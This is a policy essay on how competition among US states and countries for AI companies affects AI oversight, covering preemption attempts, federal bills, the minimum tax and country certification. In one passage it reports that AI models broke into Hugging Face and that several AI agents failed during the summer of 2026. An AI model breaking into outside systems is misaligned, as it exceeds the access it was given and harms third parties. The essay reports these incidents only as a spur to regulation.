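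Many states objected to the ban, including some that would have benefited if strict states lost companies to lax ones. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors signed another. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, led the effort to remove the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

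Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one could work only through court rulings, the loss of funding or states' fear of either. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week later. Colorado rewrote its AI law within six months, although Governor Polis had wanted to do that since 2024.

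The table shows what later proposals in Congress would have done.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | No enforcement of most laws for ten years |
| June 2026 | House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Preemption for three years |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Overrides state laws, with new federal duties |
| December 2026 | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Stronger state laws survive |

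Obernolte is a Republican from California and Trahan a Democrat from Massachusetts. A safety group complained that their draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

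By September, a Senate draft contained a different bargain. It would have overridden state laws in exchange for giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In a letter published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, a coalition asked senators for binding standards and independent audits, and urged them not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

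Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, but the Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

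In December a White House task force gave the companies until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027, so the companies are to choose auditors before it is settled what the auditors will check. Companies face no penalty for missing either date. The same administration had spent 2025 trying to stop states from imposing much weaker requirements.

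The Accord has little to do with where companies locate, since all six companies are American and none gains anything under it by moving to another state. It also does not change state laws.

### Three proposals in Congress

In the first week of December 2026, there were three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

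Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to verify developers' claims.

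The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah presented its outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities, or require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would let it ban fully automated AI research.

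The bill would create location-based oversight of a kind that only a host government can carry out. This oversight would go further than what California lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and would include a power to stop internal deployment. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of it would begin 18 months after enactment, and the bill has only one Republican sponsor and is far from having majority support.

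### Why oversight tightened while the bidding continued

In the autumn of 2026, most states still offered tax breaks for data centres, and the White House still wanted to win the AI race with China. If competition were the main influence on oversight, either of these should have kept it weak. Instead, several things shifted towards stronger oversight.

The clearest explanation is a run of incidents. The coalition letter to the Senate cited that summer's failures involving several AI agents, as well as whistleblower accounts. In July OpenAI had confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The California, New York and Illinois lawmakers called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all". The timing supports this explanation, because proposals for binding federal rules multiplied within months of the incidents. However, the incidents happened in 2026, so they cannot explain SB 53 and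 the RAISE Act, which came earlier.

Public opinion had favoured regulation for longer. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Large majorities of both parties agreed. The question is useful because respondents had to weigh rules against the supposed drawback of slower development, although they did not have to weigh them against jobs in their own state. A December 2026 poll that Hashim and colleagues mention found that voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. Opinion was already lopsided in 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state laws, so it can't explain the timing unless something else made politicians pay attention. The incidents may have done that, and so may the November elections, after which Democrats are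 due to take control of Congress in January.

Companies' positions are hard to interpret. A developer that already tests its models loses little from a law that requires its competitors to do the same, and may gain if the law replaces stricter ones. OpenAI has asked for federal rules since at least 2024. Anthropic supported SB 53, but in October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law.

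None of these positions depends on a threat to leave the country. A developer can tell California that its engineers will move to Texas, but telling Congress that they will move to Argentina is less convincing, because most of the world's AI computing is in the United States. At the federal level, companies have mostly argued about what the rules should say and which state laws the federal rules should replace. This is ordinary lobbying, which would continue even if no other government were trying to attract them.

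## Ways to limit the competition

Agreements among governments can weaken AI companies' argument that another place will offer them a better deal, though they cannot stop the companies from lobbying. Governments can agree to limit what they pay, set minimum rules, or close their markets to products from places with weak oversight. A government acting alone can attach conditions to its incentives. Most of the evidence on how well these remedies work comes from outside AI.

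### State aid in the European Union

The EU probably has the strictest limits on subsidies that any group of governments has accepted. A member state normally needs the European Commission's approval before it gives selected companies a grant or a special tax deal, and a company must repay unlawful aid with interest. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. Ireland and Apple both challenged the order and lost in the EU's highest court in 2024. Neither Ireland nor Apple wanted the money repaid, so an ordinary agreement between governments could hardly have produced that result.

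The system is weaker when the rival bidder is outside the EU. In 2023 the Commission began to let governments match foreign subsidies for some clean technologies. Germany used this exception in January 2024 to offer the battery maker Northvolt €902 million for a factory that might otherwise have gone to the United States. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

State-aid control also does little about lax oversight. A regulator that rarely inspects any company is not giving out public money, so the Commission generally cannot treat its leniency as a subsidy. Limiting subsidies alone could make competition over oversight worse if governments offer companies weaker rules instead of money.

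### Truces between American states

American states have no equivalent of the Commission. In 1991 New York, New Jersey and Connecticut agreed to stop luring one another's companies. The agreement was voluntary, and by 1994 Connecticut was paying Swiss Bank Corporation to move from Manhattan to Stamford.

Kansas and Missouri did somewhat better. In 2019 they stopped subsidising companies that merely moved jobs across the state line within the Kansas City area. But Kansas later offered a different kind of public financing for a stadium, and in December 2025 the Kansas City Chiefs, an American football team based in Missouri, announced they would move to Kansas.

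Legislators in more than a dozen states have proposed a broader compact, a binding contract among states, that would ban subsidies negotiated with individual companies. It has not taken effect. The first states to join would give up these subsidies while most of their rivals kept offering them, so each state has a reason to wait. The ban would also leave out much of the competition for data centres, because the largest tax breaks are usually exemptions open to any company that invests enough.

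Congress could impose a limit on every state at once, but has shown little interest in doing so. The courts have not imposed one either. In 2006 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Ohio's investment tax credits because the taxpayers lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether such credits were constitutional.

### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax lets other countries collect the tax that a low-tax country gives up. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that groups of companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country, though many have not enacted the rules. If the host country charges less, the country where the parent company has its headquarters can collect the difference. If the headquarters country does not, other countries where the group operates can. The host can prevent other countries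 from collecting the difference by charging a domestic top-up tax.

Suppose a company earns $100 million from a data centre in a country with a 10 per cent tax rate. The table leaves out exemptions and gives the result in millions of dollars.

| | Company pays | Host collects | Parent's country collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Minimum tax, host keeps its 10 per cent rate | 15 | 10 | 5 |
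| Minimum tax, host adds a domestic top-up | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Under the minimum tax, the low rate saves the company nothing and costs the host $5 million. Even a country that wants to stay a tax haven therefore has a reason to collect the top-up itself, which makes this agreement much less fragile than a truce.

Several low-tax countries have done so. Ireland expects €5 billion from its 15 per cent rate next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Saudi Arabia will charge a domestic top-up from January 2027, as Ata (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. But Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*,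 asks whether the minimum tax will start another round of competition through other incentives.

The exemptions make that likely for data centres. The rules exempt from the top-up an amount of profit that will eventually equal 5 per cent of payroll and the value of physical assets. At that rate, if the data centre in the example has $1 billion of equipment, the top-up will apply to only $50 million of its profit and come to $2.5 million instead of $5 million.

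A package of changes agreed in January 2026 goes further and protects some tax breaks for companies that spend money on research, staff or equipment. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*, the protected amount can be up to 5.5 per cent of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of physical assets, whichever is higher. If the $1 billion of equipment loses its value evenly over five years, depreciation is $200 million a year and the limit is $11 million. A host country could charge the full 15 per cent, give back $11 million as a credit for buying servers, and leave the company paying $4 million with no top-up due. A country that offers a 10 per cent rate instead gets no such protection. Governments that want data centres therefore have a reason to replace low rates with credits for building them.

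The same package largely exempts American companies. From 2026, foreign governments can't collect the top-up tax from groups with a US parent, either as a backstop or because an intermediate parent company is based in their country. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) traces this to a political agreement in June 2025, in which the G7 countries accepted that existing US taxes on foreign profits were strong enough. The United States is so far the only country on the OECD's list for this treatment.

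American companies still owe a host country's own top-up tax (DLA Piper, 2026), and the ordinary rules still apply to their profits for 2024 and 2025. But if the host in the example has no domestic top-up tax, an American company may keep some of the benefit of the 10 per cent rate, because US tax law averages a group's taxes across foreign countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another. This matters a great deal for AI because most frontier developers and the largest cloud companies are American.

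Argentina's Súper RIGI bill includes a response to the minimum tax. According to DLA Piper, Article 45 withdraws the income-tax benefit to the extent that the benefit would only transfer Argentine revenue to a foreign treasury. The bill's rate is already 15 per cent, but other reliefs can reduce a project's actual rate below that. For example, a project can subtract all of its tax on bank transactions from its income tax. If this reduced its tax on $100 million of profit to $10 million, and its parent company's country would collect the other $5 million, Argentina would collect the $5 million instead.

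The clause might make a company pay the $5 million twice. Countries in the minimum-tax agreement plan further work to ensure that conditional top-up taxes do not count towards the 15 per cent. Argentina's tax looks conditional because it applies only when another country would otherwise collect the money, so the parent company's country might refuse to count it. The clause might also favour American companies. Foreign governments can no longer collect the top-up from them, so Argentina would not charge it either, and an American data-centre owner could keep a tax break that a European competitor would lose.

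The minimum tax also applies only to taxes on profit, so it does not limit sales-tax exemptions for servers, cheap land or fast permits, and it has no effect on AI rules. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) promises a review of whether the revised system keeps competition fair, which Wolters Kluwer says is due by 2029. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest a further joint agreement on taxing AI agents, in case governments undercut each other on those taxes as AI replaces taxable wages.

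### Federal floors and ceilings

A common minimum standard deals with oversight directly. In federal law, a floor lets states adopt stricter rules but not weaker ones, and a ceiling does the reverse.

A federal ceiling on the strictness of state AI rules does nothing to stop a race to the bottom, although supporters of preemption often cite competition among states as a reason to impose a ceiling. Suppose states would choose a strictness of 6 on a scale of 10 if no company could leave, but competition has pushed most of them down to 3, while California has stayed at 8. A ceiling of 5 would leave the lax states at 3 and force California down to 5. A federal floor of 5 would raise the lax states to 5 and leave California at 8.

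A uniform law sets both the least and the most that states can require. It ends the competition among states and the patchwork of state laws, so its effect on oversight depends on how strict it is. The ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 would have allowed states almost no regulation of AI, whereas the three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would let stronger state laws stand.

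Many states have forbidden their own agencies to set environmental rules stricter than the federal minimum. A federal minimum for AI could encourage similar restrictions, since a legislator who wants to attract laboratories could defend that minimum as sufficient.

US law on car exhaust is a possible model for a compromise between a single federal standard and separate state rules. The federal government generally bars states from setting their own limits, but it can let California set stricter ones, which other states may copy. Manufacturers then face two standards at most. Congress could give one state a similar role in AI, but the arrangement depends on continued federal support. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling several of California's permissions, and California sued.

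### When a weak standard lowers safety

A minimum standard also has to apply to the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

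In the simplest version, the developer first brings the product to safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies divide the revenue, with a share δ for the developer. With the basic values set to 1, their profits are

U_G = δβ₁ − β₀² for the developer, and

U_D = (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)² for the specialist.

Suppose the developer and the specialist divide the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each earns a profit of 0.1875. If the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to 0.49, the developer knows that the specialist will add all the required safety if necessary, because selling the product still earns the specialist a tiny profit. The developer therefore spends nothing on safety and earns 0.245. The specialist stops at the required 0.49,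 so the product is slightly less safe than without regulation.

The loss can be larger. With the same equal division, a minimum of 0.38 is enough to make the developer stop spending, and safety then falls to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to spend.

Regulating both companies can solve the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have gained from agreeing to this themselves, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

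The model covers companies in one chain of development that have a single regulator and cannot move. It does not include governments competing to host them, so it does not show that weak federal or international minimum standards would be worse than none. It applies most clearly to proposals to regulate mainly the uses of AI, such as the one France, Germany and Italy made in 2023.

The model also assumes that customers pay for safety, which is why the companies invest in it even without regulation. Customers may pay for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but they have less reason to pay for protection against an accident that would mostly harm other people. If developers now spend very little on preventing such accidents, a weak rule would displace less voluntary effort.

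### Certifying countries instead of products

Market-access rules usually apply to a model only when a company sells it, so they can miss models that companies use internally. To close this gap, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an international organisation certify whole countries rather than companies or models. Members would refuse AI products from countries without certified oversight, as well as other goods made with AI from those countries. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries.

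Under this proposal, a developer in an uncertified country could sell abroad only if its government oversaw AI development properly, possibly including models that the developer never sold. Making one safe product for export would not be enough. Because lax oversight would lose every AI exporter in the country its foreign customers, other exporters would have a reason to oppose it.

In the two-country example, where each country bears half the harm, A gained only 1 by undercutting a strict B. If losing certification reduced the laboratory's value to A by more than 1, A would no longer gain by undercutting B. The threat of losing certification is weaker if most large markets are already lax, because the developer would lose few customers by working in an uncertified country. A group of countries with large markets would therefore have to start the certification scheme together.

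To prevent members from ignoring violations, Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that have put the trade restrictions into their own law. A member would then need to change its law to avoid punishing a violator. But if one large market left, others might follow.

National regulators would inspect the laboratories in their own countries, partly because governments would not want foreign inspectors to learn industrial secrets. The organisation would check that the regulators were doing their job, and it could inspect companies for small countries that asked for help. The proposal outlines licences for developers that use more than a certain amount of computing, for training large models, and for running data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computers to unlicensed developers.

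Aviation is the closest precedent. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. It cannot ground a plane, but the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards. Worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must explain a large part of that improvement.

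The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This is good evidence that pressure on countries can change their laws, but passing laws is easier than enforcing them effectively, so the task force also judges countries on 11 practical outcomes.

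AI would be harder to police than either. Officials can see an aircraft when it lands at an airport, but a company can copy software abroad without passing customs. Almost any product might have involved AI at some stage, so officials would need to trace where AI was used through long supply chains. The organisation might also need to know the latest research to set good standards, and the countries with that knowledge would be reluctant to share it. The proposal also excludes military AI built under a government's direct authority, so a government could try to escape inspection by moving its most sensitive work into a military programme.

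Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, wanted a global summit to start the process and agree on the organisation's structure within six months. Summits followed in Britain, South Korea, France and India, but none created a certification body. The nearest result was a network of government AI safety institutes, launched in 2024, which share testing methods but cannot bar anyone from a market.

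The EU already does something similar with privacy. It lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the Commission has judged adequate, including Japan and South Korea. The EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States in 2015 and 2020, and the Commission approved a new one each time. A certifier may find it hard to refuse to certify a country whose products its members depend on.

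### Conditions on the incentive

A government can also act alone by attaching conditions to its incentives. For example, it could give a data centre a tax break only if the owner let inspectors in, met a security standard and rented computers only to developers who accepted safety audits.

A company should accept conditions that cost it less than the incentive is worth. An audit costing a few million dollars a year would do little to deter a company, given Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of what state tax breaks are worth to a data centre. Offering faster access to electricity might give a government even more influence than tax breaks, at a lower cost. Britain aims to speed up grid connections by up to five years in its AI Growth Zones, and Australia has promised regulatory priority to data centres that serve its national interests, for instance by funding renewable energy.

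The conditions that governments have attached to tax breaks mostly concern energy, water, jobs and local investment, as in Brazil's Redata scheme. No tax break seems to depend on an independent audit of the AI models running in the data center.

The United States has attached security conditions to chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave countries different levels of access to advanced chips, partly according to their security relationship with the United States, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. That November, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. These conditions are meant mainly to prevent rivals such as China from getting the chips and the models that run on them,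 so a company could protect a model from theft and still run it unsafely.

Conditions on an incentive are most useful when the company keeps needing the incentive. A sales-tax exemption for servers gives a state influence each time the owner replaces them. A government that guarantees a low tax rate for 30 years gives up much of this influence, unless the original agreement lets it withdraw the benefit when the company violates the conditions.

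A state that attaches safety conditions to its money may lose developers to another state that offers the same money without conditions. A state with spare electricity, or something else that its rivals lack, can set stricter conditions. Where developers rent their computers, the conditions would also have to require the computers' owner to include safety duties in its leases.

### Objections to acting together

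Poorer countries have reason to suspect that some common standards would let rich countries act as a cartel. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a bloc hosting much of the world's AI infrastructure could gain power comparable to that of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They present this as an attraction for democracies, but a country outside the bloc could reasonably see it as a threat. The new exemptions from the minimum tax raise a similar concern, because countries that already have many workers and machines can offer companies more tax breaks shielded from that tax than countries with few.

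Trager and colleagues propose giving countries without frontier developers seats on the certifying organisation's board, but recognise that the most advanced countries might join only if they had more influence. Free help with inspections would make membership cheaper for small governments but would not give them much say over the standards.

Common rules can also spread a mistake. The EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models, so if every government had adopted it as a fixed standard, they would all have had to add those duties later. A minimum standard reduces this risk because governments can still try stricter rules, but it stops them from testing whether a lighter rule would work as well.

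A country's refusal to join an agreement matters less if AI developers would struggle to work there. A small country with no AI rules but few chips, researchers or reliable power stations would probably attract little frontier development. But if the United States stayed outside a certification scheme, members would have to block most of the best AI models or make an exception for them. Governments faced a similar choice about American companies in the minimum-tax negotiations and made an exception.
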